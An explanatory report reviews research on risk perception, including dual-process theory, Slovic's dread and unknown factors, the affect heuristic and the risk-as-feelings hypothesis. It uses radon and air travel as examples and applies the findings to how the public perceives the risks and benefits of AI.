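# Risk as feelings: why hazards known only through statistics arouse little fear, and what this means for warnings about AI

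## The two ways people respond to a hazard

Research on risk perception studies how people judge hazards, and why their reactions are so often out of proportion to the number of deaths. Radon, for example, is a radioactive gas without smell or color that seeps out of soil and rock into buildings. In 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still ranked it as the second-leading cause of lung cancer in the United States, after smoking. The EPA estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year, about 2,900 of them among people who never smoked. Yet many householders never test for it. Many airline passengers, on the other hand, worry about flying, though the worldwide risk of death was one per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, down from one per 350,000 in 1968–1977, according to MIT News.

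Dividing 21,000 radon deaths among about 340 million Americans gives one death per 16,000 people a year. For someone who boards ten flights a year, the yearly risk of death from flying is about one in 1.4 million. The comparison is crude, because people who have smoked bear most of the radon risk. But even the 2,900 deaths among people who never smoked, averaged over the whole population, give a risk more than ten times the flyer's.

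The radon figure has to be calculated because a lung cancer caused by radon looks like any other, so nobody can list the victims. A plane crash, by contrast, leaves wreckage, names and news footage. Radon is a *statistical hazard*, which is a danger that people know through numbers, models or expert reports rather than through harm they have seen or suffered.

Researchers also distinguish between several things that people ordinarily call "feeling". *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues) uses *affect* to mean a quick sense that something is good or bad, which a person may or may not notice. Its example is a reader's reaction to the word "treasure" or the word "hate". An emotion such as fear is stronger and more specific, and tends to involve the body. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) also distinguishes emotions by when they are felt.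 An *anticipatory emotion*, such as fear or dread, is one a person feels now at the thought of a risk, as when a passenger's stomach tightens at takeoff. An *anticipated emotion* is one the person expects to feel later, once the outcome is known. A passenger who buys travel insurance because she would regret not having it is acting on an anticipated emotion, and may be calm when she buys it. Similarly, a householder can know that a cancer diagnosis would be terrible and still feel nothing about the basement.

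Ignorance of the odds does not fully explain the mismatch between fear and risk. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people without any phobia commonly have a strong fear of airplane crashes, even though they recognize that crashes are highly unlikely, and little fear of car accidents.

### Association and analysis

Psychologists usually explain such splits with a *dual-process theory*, which holds that the mind handles information in two ways. Weber's *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* sets out a version for hazards, in which one system works by association. It links things that occur together or resemble each other, so a person who falls ill after a meal comes to dislike that food and avoid similar ones. This system is fast and automatic, and it depends on experience. The other system is analytic and applies rules that people must be taught, such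 as those of probability or formal logic. It is slow, requires conscious attention, and does not start by itself, because the person first has to see that a rule applies.

People have almost no way to learn to fear radon by association. It has no smell to connect with illness, and lung cancer takes many years to develop, according to *Radon and Your Health* from the CDC, the US public health agency, so people never notice an exposure and then see harm follow. If anything, each uneventful evening leads them to associate the living room with safety. Householders have to respond analytically instead, by ordering a test, comparing the result with the 4 picocuries per liter at which the EPA recommends repairs, and spending money on the basis of that comparison.

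How people learn about a risk can change what they choose. In an experiment Weber ran with Shafir and Blais, people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Of the people who learned this by drawing as many cards as they liked, 24% preferred the sure $9, compared with 72% of those who saw the payoffs and odds in pie charts. Weber's explanation is that people who sample give the most weight to recent draws, which usually don't include a rare bad card. People therefore give rare harms too little weight most of the time, and too much just after one happens.

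This result fits the radon case, but it also contradicts any simple rule that numbers have little effect on people, because the cautious people in the experiment were the ones who saw pie charts. However, they were comparing small sums of money with the odds in front of them, and somebody had already got them to pay attention, which nobody has done for the owner of an untested house.

Sometimes the two kinds of thinking produce conflicting answers at the same time. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Denes-Raj and Epstein offered people a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean. People often chose a bowl with, for example, 7 red beans in 100 over a bowl with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Those reports matter more than the choices, which bad arithmetic alone could have produced. Loewenstein and colleagues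 built their *risk-as-feelings hypothesis* on conflicts like this one. The hypothesis is that emotional reactions to a risk have different causes from reasoned judgments of it, and often drive behavior when the two differ.

### The objection that there are no two systems

The theory goes by many names. Writers on risk contrast the "experiential" with the "rational" or the "associative" with the "rule-based", and the wider public knows the pair as "System 1" and "System 2". Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, compared the definitions behind such pairs, partly by using a language model to score how similar they are in meaning, and concluded that they describe much the same thing. This helps in reading the literature, but it doesn't show that the theory researchers share is correct. Critics have attacked it for two decades, and Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend a dual-process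 theory, open their paper with several hostile quotations.

The most damaging objection concerns the features said to distinguish the two types of mental process. Textbooks describe one type as unconscious, effortless, unintended and hard to control, and the other as the reverse on every count. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) and a letter the same year, *The Insidious Number Two*, David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue that nobody has ever shown that these features go together, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. A practiced touch typist, for example, works quickly and with little effort, but types on purpose and can stop at will. If the features can occur in any combination, researchers learn nothing by sorting mental processes into two types, and Melnikoff and Bargh want the field to stop doing so.

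Pennycook, Evans, Stanovich and two other dual-process theorists replied that their theory never needed the whole list, because one defining difference is enough. For Evans and Stanovich, that difference is autonomy, meaning that a Type 1 process runs whenever its trigger appears, without direction from higher-level control. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature yields no predictions if no other features accompany it. They also quoted passages in which the same theorists still describe Type 1 processes as fast and effortless as well as autonomous.

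Melnikoff and Bargh have the stronger argument, at least against the list of features, but their evidence does not fully support their remedy. Nobody has measured the correlations between the features, but that does not show that they are zero, and Evans and Stanovich claimed only that some features go together imperfectly.

Most of the claims that research on risk depends on still hold if "system" means only "kind of process". A person can have both a feeling about a hazard and a judgment of it. The two can respond to different information, so they can conflict. Researchers can test each of these claims directly, and none requires the feeling to be unconscious, quick, or beyond control. Worry, for example, is often slow and fully conscious, and can involve hours of deliberate thought.

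A reaction that has one feature attributed to the associative system need not have the others. Weber calls this system evolutionarily older, shared with birds and insects, and hard-wired in its basic mechanisms. Each of those claims needs its own evidence. Showing that a reaction is emotional does not provide that evidence, nor does it show that argument cannot change the reaction. From here on, this report uses "associative" and "analytic" to describe ways of handling information, not parts of the brain.

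### Dread and the unknown

Feelings about a hazard may have causes of their own, and survey researchers were already looking for them in the 1970s, before most of the theory existed. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, new, controllable and likely to kill each risk was. The best-known account of this research is Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which placed 81 hazards on a map with two axes.

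The axes come from factor analysis, which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together and replaces each group with one combined score. Hazards that people rate as uncontrollable also tend to get high ratings for killing many people at once, for being fatal and for arousing gut-level dread. These ratings combine into the *dread* factor. A second group of ratings, for how new a hazard seems, how slowly its effects appear and how poorly scientists or those exposed understand it, makes up the *unknown* factor.

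Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study almost unchanged with 75 Americans whom they recruited online. The same two factors appeared and accounted for 84% of the variance in the nine ratings. The order in which people ranked the 30 items by risk had also barely moved in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the old ranking and the new. Four of the items show what the method picks up:

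| Hazard | Perceived risk of death (least risky item = 10) | Dread (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.28 | 5.97 | 2.19 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.68 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 4.41 |
| X-rays | 20 | 2.49 | 2.01 | 3.52 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both involve ionizing radiation, but people respond to them very differently, so the physical agent alone does not determine the response. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents correctly judged that motor vehicles kill more people than aviation, but they gave aviation a much higher dread rating.

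The sample of 75 people is small, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averages hide how much individuals differ. Correlations among averages for 30 hazards also cannot show that dread causes any one person's judgment. The wording of the dread scale is another weakness. Respondents rate whether a hazard is one that "people have great dread for", and they can do this while completely calm. *Dread* in these studies is thus a rating of what a hazard is like, and the studies did not measure physical signs of fear such as pulse.

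The unknown factor is harder to interpret than summaries of this research suggest. In the replication, people rated hazards that scored higher on dread as riskier, as expected, but they rated hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor as less risky, and the two effects were about the same size. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered the nine characteristics separately, risk ratings were higher for newer hazards and for hazards that the people exposed to them understood well. With nine overlapping predictors and only 30 hazards, those separate estimates deserve little weight. Still, it would be rash to assume that people fear a danger because it is unfamiliar. Radon was not on the list, but it would probably score high on the unknown factor and low on dread, because its effects are delayed, people can't detect it without a test, and it kills them one at a time. In these data, people saw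 the least risk in hazards with that combination of scores.

### Opposite predictions for AI

The two lines of research lead to opposite forecasts of how much people will fear the catastrophe described in warnings about advanced AI. That catastrophe, which in some versions is human extinction, would be involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal, and it would kill enormous numbers of people at once. These characteristics make up the dread factor. The technology is also new, and even experts disagree about how it might go wrong. Nuclear power stood out on both factors in the 1978 study, and it is the usual example of a technology that people fear more than its record of deaths justifies. That precedent suggests that people will fear AI too much.

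If the associative account is right, we would expect people to fear AI too little. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe of the kind the warnings describe, so there are no survivors' stories or photographs to arouse fear. People have to follow arguments, test results and forecasts before they see anything to be afraid of. Weber thinks global warming has a similar problem, because analysis gives cause for serious concern but "the affective system" fails to send an early warning.

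To say that people fear a hazard too much or too little, we need a measure of how dangerous it is. Death figures provide a rough measure for radon and flying. AI catastrophe has no such record, so we would have to rely on people's estimates of its probability, which differ widely.

The two forecasts can both be right if they concern different responses. People may well rate AI high on dread in a questionnaire, because the outcome in the warnings is dreadful, yet feel very little anticipatory fear afterward. Researchers cannot distinguish this from real alarm using ratings alone. They would need to measure the feeling itself, or see whether people act on the risk when doing so requires some sacrifice.

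## How a general feeling stands in for a risk estimate

Even a calm answer to a questionnaire about risk may come from a feeling, though one much weaker than fear. Slovic's research group in Oregon argues that when people have to say how risky something is, they often answer from their affect, meaning their good or bad feeling toward it. The group calls this effort-saving rule of thumb the *affect heuristic*.

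The idea began as an explanation for why people's ratings of risk and benefit move in opposite directions. As Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, people see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. This is puzzling because, across the activities a society permits, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. People accept a serious danger only when they get something for it, and they tend to ban whatever is both dangerous and useless.

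In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic had people rate activities such as using pesticides for risk and benefit, and also on scales from good to bad and from nice to awful. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. This suggests that a general feeling about the activity influenced both judgments.

The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit may partly reflect accurate judgment. Cigarettes are dangerous and do little good, so a list with enough hazards like them will show an inverse relation even if everybody judges each item correctly. Finucane and colleagues argue that risk and benefit rise together in the world, but they do not measure whether this is true. Differences between people's judgments of a single item are better evidence. If the people who see the most risk in food preservatives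 also see the least benefit in them, the choice of items cannot explain the relation.

### From a name to a rating

According to Slovic and colleagues, a person's mental images, which include words and symbols as well as pictures, pick up good or bad feelings of varying strength over a lifetime. When the person hears the name of a hazard, some of these images come to mind, and the feelings attached to them form what the group calls an "affect pool". The person senses whether the pool is good or bad overall, which is much easier than listing pros and cons or recalling past cases, and uses that impression to answer whichever question the researcher asks. Someone with a bad impression of nuclear power, for example, rates it "very risky" on one scale and "not very beneficial" on the other.

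Slovic and colleagues describe some men who were counseled about prostate cancer screening. The men recognized that the information was unfavorable to the test, but they still felt good about prevention and concluded that the test's benefits must outweigh its risks.

Finucane and colleagues saw that the survey results could also be explained without feeling. Someone asked to rate the risk of X-rays might subtract the benefit from the harm and report the difference. If people rated benefit in the same way, the subtraction alone would make high risk ratings go with low benefit ratings. The team ran two experiments to find out whether feeling was involved.

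### The original experiments

The first experiment used time pressure because subtraction takes more time and thought than consulting a feeling. Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. Twenty-eight had 5.2 seconds for each rating before the computer began to beep. The other 26 could take as long as they wanted.

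The inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit was stronger among the hurried students. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two judgments across students, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relation and 0 no relation. The average was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic beverages, the correlation was −0.71 with time pressure and 0.07 without it, and for nuclear power plants it was −0.30 and −0.07.

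Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the relation "increased greatly" under time pressure, but a study of 54 students is too small to establish that. The difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. Across the items, the correlation within each student's own ratings averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without, a difference that only just reached p = .05 on a one-tailed test, the more lenient kind. The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students finished their risk ratings in 101 seconds on average and the others in 127, a difference of about one second per item.

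The second experiment is more informative because the researchers gave people information about either risk or benefit and measured how their ratings of both changed. They had 219 students at the University of Oregon rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rate them again. Each student's texts described only high risk, only low risk, only high benefit or only low benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described the industry's good accident record and the federal regulators at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

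The study made 12 such comparisons, one for each combination of three technologies and four kinds of text. In ten of them, the average rating of the attribute the text did not mention moved as the affect heuristic predicts. Individual students' ratings were much less consistent. The text moved the rating it was meant to move in only half of the 657 cases. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. The heuristic therefore describes a tendency in averages and is not a reliable way to predict what a particular person will say.

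### A larger replication

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment online with the original texts and technologies. They tested 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. The table gives the average change in the rating of whichever attribute the text left out.

| What people read about | Rating of the other attribute | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
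|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The fourth failed, even though the texts about low benefit convinced people that the benefits were low. Both of Finucane's exceptions also came from low-benefit texts, so the failure is probably not due to chance. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may arouse little feeling, or that people may realize that useless technologies are seldom dangerous. In the second case, the ratings also depend partly on ordinary reasoning.

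The replication is strong evidence that information about one attribute shifts judgments of the other, but it does not show that feeling causes the shift, because neither study measured how people felt about the technologies. For example, a reader who learns that regulators watch every nuclear plant might infer that the plants must be useful enough to justify the effort. Efendic and colleagues add that people may treat "risky" and "beneficial" as other words for "bad" and "good". They also mention later work in which the examples people recalled influenced judged risk more than their feelings did. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, which was the more direct attempt to separate feeling from analysis.

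One explanation that doesn't involve emotion is that people who rate both risks and benefits try to keep their answers consistent. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested this on 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35, who rated 64 activities. One group rated only the risks, another only the benefits, and a third rated both. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings across activities was −0.86 when they came from different people and −0.85 when they came from the same people, so a wish to be consistent cannot explain it. Accurate ratings could still explain much of the correlation, since the activities ranged from reading a book to taking ecstasy.

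### Measuring the feeling itself

To show that a feeling produces the ratings, researchers need to measure it separately from them. They usually do this through word association. They give people a name, such as "nuclear power", ask for the first words or pictures that come to mind, and then have them rate each one from very negative to very positive. Someone who answers "Chernobyl", "waste" and "clean air", and rates them −2, −1 and +1, has an average of −0.67, which serves as the person's affect score. Scales such as good–bad are quicker to use, but they don't reveal the associations behind the score.

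Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish risk researcher, objects that "affect" in this research is not emotion in the ordinary sense. Someone who has concluded that nuclear power is a bad idea will rate it as bad on any scale, so the affect rating partly restates an attitude that the person may have reached by thinking. Sjöberg argues that real emotion has only a minor role in perceived risk, and that the severity of the possible consequences matters much more.

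These measures of affect are open to the objection that they partly measure beliefs about risk. One of the scales Alhakami and Slovic used ran from "dread" to "not dread", and rating a hazard on that scale is close to rating its risk a second time. Word association has a similar weakness, because a person who thinks of "danger" on hearing "nuclear power" and marks that word as negative has mostly reported a belief about risk.

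Townsend, Spence and Knowles (2013), in *Investigating the operation of the affect heuristic*, tried to detect feelings without asking about them. They analyzed data from 149 students. Computer tasks measured how fast the students responded when words such as "uranium" or "greenhouse" were paired with good or bad words, or with words about risk or benefit. If the affect heuristic depends on automatic associations, these speeds should predict the risk and benefit ratings that people give in a hurry. The speeds did not predict those ratings for either nuclear power or climate change, but the students' stated attitudes did, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.44.

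This result gives Sjöberg only weak support, because the test was poor. The speed tasks had a reliability of 0.3 at best, while researchers usually want at least 0.7, and an unreliable measure can hardly predict anything. Townsend and colleagues also measured use of the heuristic by the size of the gap between a person's risk and benefit ratings, ignoring which was higher. An admirer and an opponent of nuclear power could therefore get the same score, so a task that measures how much people like nuclear power is bound to predict that score badly.

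A better reply to Sjöberg comes from experiments that change people's feelings without giving them a new argument. Efendic and colleagues and Skagerlund and colleagues both describe two such experiments. Keller and coworkers evoked negative feelings with photographs of houses in flooded regions, and people then judged the risk to be higher. But the photographs also contain information about how bad a flood is. Västfjäll and coworkers avoided this problem by studying bad moods unrelated to the hazards, and found that these moods strengthened the inverse relation between risk and benefit. An unrelated mood should make no difference if people are only restating settled attitudes.

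Efendic and colleagues got a different result when they recorded their American participants' existing mood. The inverse relation was stronger among those who felt more pleasant. Few participants felt bad, so this doesn't strictly contradict the earlier finding, but it leaves the effect of mood unsettled. The experiments show that feelings can shift risk ratings, but a survey score labeled "affect" also reflects a good deal of plain opinion, and a strongly negative score is not evidence that anyone is afraid.

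### Hazards with no image, and hazards with a pleasant one

If people judge risk partly by the feelings they attach to images, then a hazard that calls up no image gives them no bad feeling to judge it by. For many householders, radon is such a hazard. Finucane and colleagues expected people to rely more on affect when something evokes images that carry clear feelings, and Slovic and colleagues describe a case in which the same number had different effects depending on the image that came with it.

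In that study, experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would probably commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. Follow-up studies suggested that this was because a percentage brought to mind one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while "out of every 100" brought to mind violent patients, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone". A statistic can arouse feeling if its wording leads people to imagine the harm. The clinicians could do so because they already had some idea of what a violent patient looks like, which a number alone could not have given them.

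People may also underestimate dangers that share a name with something they like. In the replication, reading about a technology's benefits lowered its judged risk by 0.62 points. By the same logic, a person who hears "AI" and thinks of a chatbot that helped with a difficult letter would judge AI in general to be safer, including dangers that the chatbot gives no information about, such as losing control of a far more powerful system. If the failed prediction also fails for AI, critics who persuade people that AI is useless will not make it seem more dangerous by doing so.

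Both are predictions, and the second is only about modest changes. A text shifted people's ratings of the quality it didn't mention by at most about one point out of ten, and the researchers measured the shift minutes after people had read it.

### Risk, benefit and feeling in ratings of AI

Researchers have begun to collect the ratings needed to test these ideas on AI, though they rarely measure the feeling well. *LLMs for health* (2026) reports a study of whether people would use AI chatbots for health questions. When both ratings were used to predict intention to use a chatbot, the coefficient was 0.51 for perceived benefits and −0.16 for perceived risks, so intention was much more closely related to perceived benefits. The results were similar for people's willingness to tell a chatbot about themselves. This fits the idea that people feel well disposed toward a useful product and that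 this feeling outweighs their worries about it, but someone sensibly weighing benefits against risks would also give such answers. A person might also happily use a health chatbot while dreading what later systems could do.

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports what people picture when they think of AI. The researchers collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI over 12 months from a nationally representative American sample, and sorted them into 20 dominant ones. This is close to a word-association study, except that language models scored how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI seem, whereas in the classic method people rate their own associations. The models' scores can't show whether a metaphor such as "tool" pleases one person and leaves another cold.

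AI clearly brings images to people's minds, whereas radon may not. In a 2019 British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, a quarter of respondents associated AI primarily with robots. For AI, it is therefore more useful to ask which image comes to mind than whether one does, since a helpful assistant and a hostile robot would arouse opposite feelings.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed ratings, which come from Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Each of 1,100 participants rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be positive or negative. Converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the average ratings were 35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for how positive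 the development would be. On average, participants viewed these developments somewhat negatively, but this result depends on the list of statements, which included crime, warfare and surveillance.

Ratings of risk and benefit were negatively correlated here too, at −0.52 across the 71 statements. Part of this correlation must again reflect accurate judgment, since AI "misused by criminals" is both harmful and of no use to the person answering. There were exceptions. For example, people rated AI that creates valuable works of art as fairly safe but quite useless, whereas a single good or bad feeling would have led them to rate it as either safe and useful or risky and useless.

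Across people, the correlation was stronger, at −0.64. Those who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit in it, as the affect heuristic would predict if people differ in how much they like AI. The random selection of statements probably inflated this correlation somewhat, because a participant who was given many statements like "AI decides about our death" would have rated risk high and benefit low, whatever her general feeling about AI.

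The positive–negative item is the German survey's closest measure of affect, but it cannot show that feeling came before the judgments of risk and benefit. Ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in the item across statements, and an independent feeling would be unlikely to match them so closely. The item looks much more like an overall judgment that people reached after considering harm and usefulness, as Sjöberg's objection would lead us to expect.

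The survey also suggests that people don't apply one feeling to everything called AI. Overall ratings ranged from +24 for AI that improves our health to −66 for AI that criminals misuse. Someone who likes a medical chatbot can apparently still dislike other uses of AI, at least when somebody names the use. Goodwill toward a product should therefore protect AI's reputation less when a warning describes a particular harm than when people are thinking about AI in general.

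*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the same 1,100 Germans with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. The experts rated AI's risk at 19 and its benefit at +15, while the public rated them at 35 and −5. Again, the group that saw less risk saw more benefit. The experts may like AI more because they chose to work on it or because they know more about it, and group averages cannot separate the two explanations.

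All of these German ratings are also limited as evidence about feeling, because each statement described what AI would do and participants did not need to come up with an image themselves. People usually just hear "AI", in an advertisement or a conversation about work, and any feeling they have depends on what the word brings to mind. To study that feeling, researchers would need to use the old method of asking people for their own associations with AI, having them rate each one, and comparing those ratings with how likely they think a catastrophe is.

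## Why fear and judgment of the same risk can differ

An airline passenger can know the odds of a crash, believe them, and still be frightened at takeoff. The affect heuristic, which explains how a mild feeling can shape someone's estimate of a risk, does not account for this fear. Loewenstein and colleagues proposed the risk-as-feelings hypothesis to explain such cases. It must also explain why a householder can accept that radon could kill him and feel no fear.

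### The model, path by path

In the model, a person's reasoned evaluation of a risk depends mainly on the possible outcomes, including anticipated emotions such as regret, and on how likely those outcomes are. A passenger who evaluates a flight this way weighs the trip she wants to make against the tiny probability of a fatal crash, and concludes that she should go.

Her fear depends on the same outcomes and probabilities, but differently. For example, it changes little when the probability of a crash changes. It also depends on things that should hardly affect a reasoned evaluation, such as how vividly she can picture a crash, how soon the plane leaves and what mood she is in. A film about a plane crash that she watched last night may make her much more afraid of today's flight, even though it taught her nothing about the flight's safety.

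The evaluation and the feeling also influence each other. The passenger may calm down when she realizes that a loud thump was only the landing gear, and she may think a crash more likely while she is frightened. Few psychologists dispute either effect. In support of the second, Johnson and Tversky found that people who had just read sad newspaper articles estimated a higher risk of death from causes such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones.

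Finally, the evaluation and the feeling both affect what the person does. Loewenstein and colleagues wrote "behavior" instead of "decision" in their diagram because a driver who slams on the brakes on an icy road has not made a decision in the usual sense. They expect behavior to follow the feeling often, though not always, when it conflicts with the evaluation.

They acknowledge that two of these paths are controversial. They claim that a risky situation can arouse feeling directly, before the person has evaluated it, and that reasoned evaluation changes behavior at least partly by changing how the person feels. Cottle and Klineberg had put forward an extreme version of the second claim in 1974, arguing that people care about delayed or uncertain consequences only to the degree that thinking about them arouses feeling now. If that were true, a warning that convinced people without frightening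 them would not change what they did.

### How the model differs from its rivals

Economists usually model risky choice with *expected-utility theory*. For each option, a person multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here each x is an outcome, p is its probability, and u(x) is its utility, meaning how much it is worth to the person choosing. She picks the option with the highest total. She may be terrified as she chooses, but fear is not a term in the sum, so it cannot change her choice.

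In the 1980s, some theorists made room for emotion by counting anticipated regret and disappointment among the outcomes of a choice. In their theories, a person weights these feelings by their probability, like any other outcome, so the fear a person feels while deciding still plays no part in the calculation. Isen and coworkers used anticipated emotion to explain even the effects of a person's present mood. They found that people they had put in a good mood, for example with a small bag of candy, were more optimistic about winning a lottery but much less willing to gamble. Their explanation was that happy people expect a loss to spoil their mood.

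The affect heuristic gives present feelings a larger role, but mainly as information people use to judge a risk, so feeling, judgment and behavior agree. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that feelings usually work this way, but add that a strong feeling can lead people to do what they themselves think is a mistake.

The terms "risk as feelings" and "the affect heuristic" are easy to confuse. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) uses the first for people's instinctive reactions to danger and the second for reliance on those reactions. So a writer who mentions "risk as feelings" may not mean that fear and judgment conflict.

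Experiments can distinguish the affect heuristic from the risk-as-feelings hypothesis if researchers measure judgment as well as behavior. Suppose people become more afraid of flying and fly less. If they also rate flying as riskier, the affect heuristic explains both changes. If their rating stays the same, the risk-as-feelings hypothesis explains why they fly less, but the affect heuristic does not.

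The model can fit almost any behavior after the fact, because feeling and evaluation can agree, conflict or change each other. It can make predictions only if some factors change the feeling while leaving the evaluation mostly unchanged. Loewenstein and colleagues recognize this and focus mostly on identifying such factors. Apart from people's weak response to probability, the main ones are how vividly people imagine the outcome, how soon it might happen, and whether humans evolved to fear it readily.

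### Vividness

People's emotional reactions to a risk seem to depend largely on the images they form of it. Most readers feel more when they read that a truck rolled onto Jack's car and crushed his skull than when they read that Jack died in a car accident, even though he dies in both cases.

The usual evidence that vividness affects choice comes from *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* by Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993). They asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. The average offer was $14.12 for a policy that covered only death from terrorism, and $12.13 for one that covered death from any cause. The broader policy pays out whenever the narrower one does, so nobody who follows expected-utility theory would value it less. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people offered more for the terrorism policy because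 "terrorist acts" brings a frightening picture to mind and "all possible causes" does not.

Johnson (2004), in *Rediscovering Risk*, attributes the result to memory, so fear may be the wrong explanation. People judge an event to be more likely when examples come to mind easily, as examples of terrorism do. On this account, the respondents misjudged the risk, and their fear need not have conflicted with their judgment. Another result from the same study supports this reading. People offered $89.10 for insurance that covered hospital stays caused by disease, $69.55 for stays caused by accidents, and $41.53 for stays with any cause. "Disease" is surely less frightening than "terrorism", yet naming it more than doubled the price people offered, while naming terrorism added 16%. All the purchases were hypothetical, and neither Johnson nor Loewenstein's group cites any measure of how afraid the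 respondents were.

Two other studies better separate feeling from estimated probability. Kunreuther and coworkers found that people are much more likely to buy flood or earthquake insurance if they have been through such a disaster or know someone who has. This remained true after the researchers controlled for how likely people thought another disaster was, so experience did more than raise that estimate. It may have made people worry, but people who have seen a flood up close may also know more about insurance.

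Shiv and Huber had people choose between pairs of products. One product had a dull drawback, such as a higher price, and the other had a frightening one, such as a computer's lack of power protection. When the researchers asked people to think about their feelings, the frightening drawback counted for more in their choices, unless the researchers also told them not to imagine using the product. The instructions added no facts about the products, so this is fairly direct evidence that fear affects choices through mental images.

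### Closeness in time

A danger usually becomes more frightening as it approaches, even if the person thinks it no more likely and no worse than before. Breznitz (1971) told people that they would receive a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. Those who had to wait 12 minutes had a lower average heart rate than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. In Monat (1976), the waits were 1, 3 and 12 minutes, and people with shorter waits had faster heartbeats and sweatier skin and reported more anxiety. A shorter wait gave people no obvious reason to think the shock more likely or more severe.

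Ned Welch, one of the four psychologists who proposed the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, tested whether this rise in fear changes behavior. He offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, Welch let all of them reconsider. Six of the nine volunteers withdrew, but none of those who had refused changed their minds. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that the volunteers lost their nerve as the moment approached.

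Fear was probably not the only reason students backed out. Liberman and Trope have shown that people give more weight to practical difficulties as an event gets closer, and Loewenstein's group accepts that the two effects overlap. The contrast with the refusers is also less striking than it looks, because a student who had said no a week earlier had no reason to prepare a joke, so accepting at the last minute was harder than backing out.

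These delays lasted minutes or a week, so we can infer little from them about whether people fear a disaster expected in five years more than one expected in 20. Neither disaster is imminent as a shock in three minutes is. People can also dwell on distant dangers, as patients with some stress disorders do. *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* uses "fear" only for feelings about immediate or imminent harm, and "anxiety" when the harm is uncertain or far away. By that definition, hardly anybody could fear radon, but a householder could be very anxious about it. The term *anticipatory emotion* covers both.

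### Evolved readiness

Psychologists can create a new fear response in the laboratory by *conditioning*, which means repeatedly pairing something neutral, such as a tone, with something unpleasant, typically a mild electric shock. Eventually the tone alone produces bodily reactions such as a change in heart rate. Öhman found that people acquired such reactions more readily to pictures of snakes and spiders than to pictures of flowers, mushrooms or geometric figures. Some fears seem to require no learning. Rats that grew up in cages and never met a cat show signs of fear when they smell cat fur.

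Loewenstein and colleagues infer that evolution has prepared people to fear certain dangers. They expect people to feel little fear of deadly things too recent for evolution to have shaped their reactions, such as cars and guns, even when people recognize the threat. Householders who know about radon and ignore it would fit this pattern.

However, the experiments compared snakes with flowers and mushrooms, not with cars or guns. People hear from childhood that snakes are dangerous and flowers are not, so participants may have associated snakes with danger before the experiments began. That would not explain why cage-raised monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers by watching another monkey on tape. Testing the claim about cars and guns would still require comparing snakes with modern objects that people know to be just as deadly. Loewenstein's group also cites McNally for a contrary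 view of the conditioning evidence.

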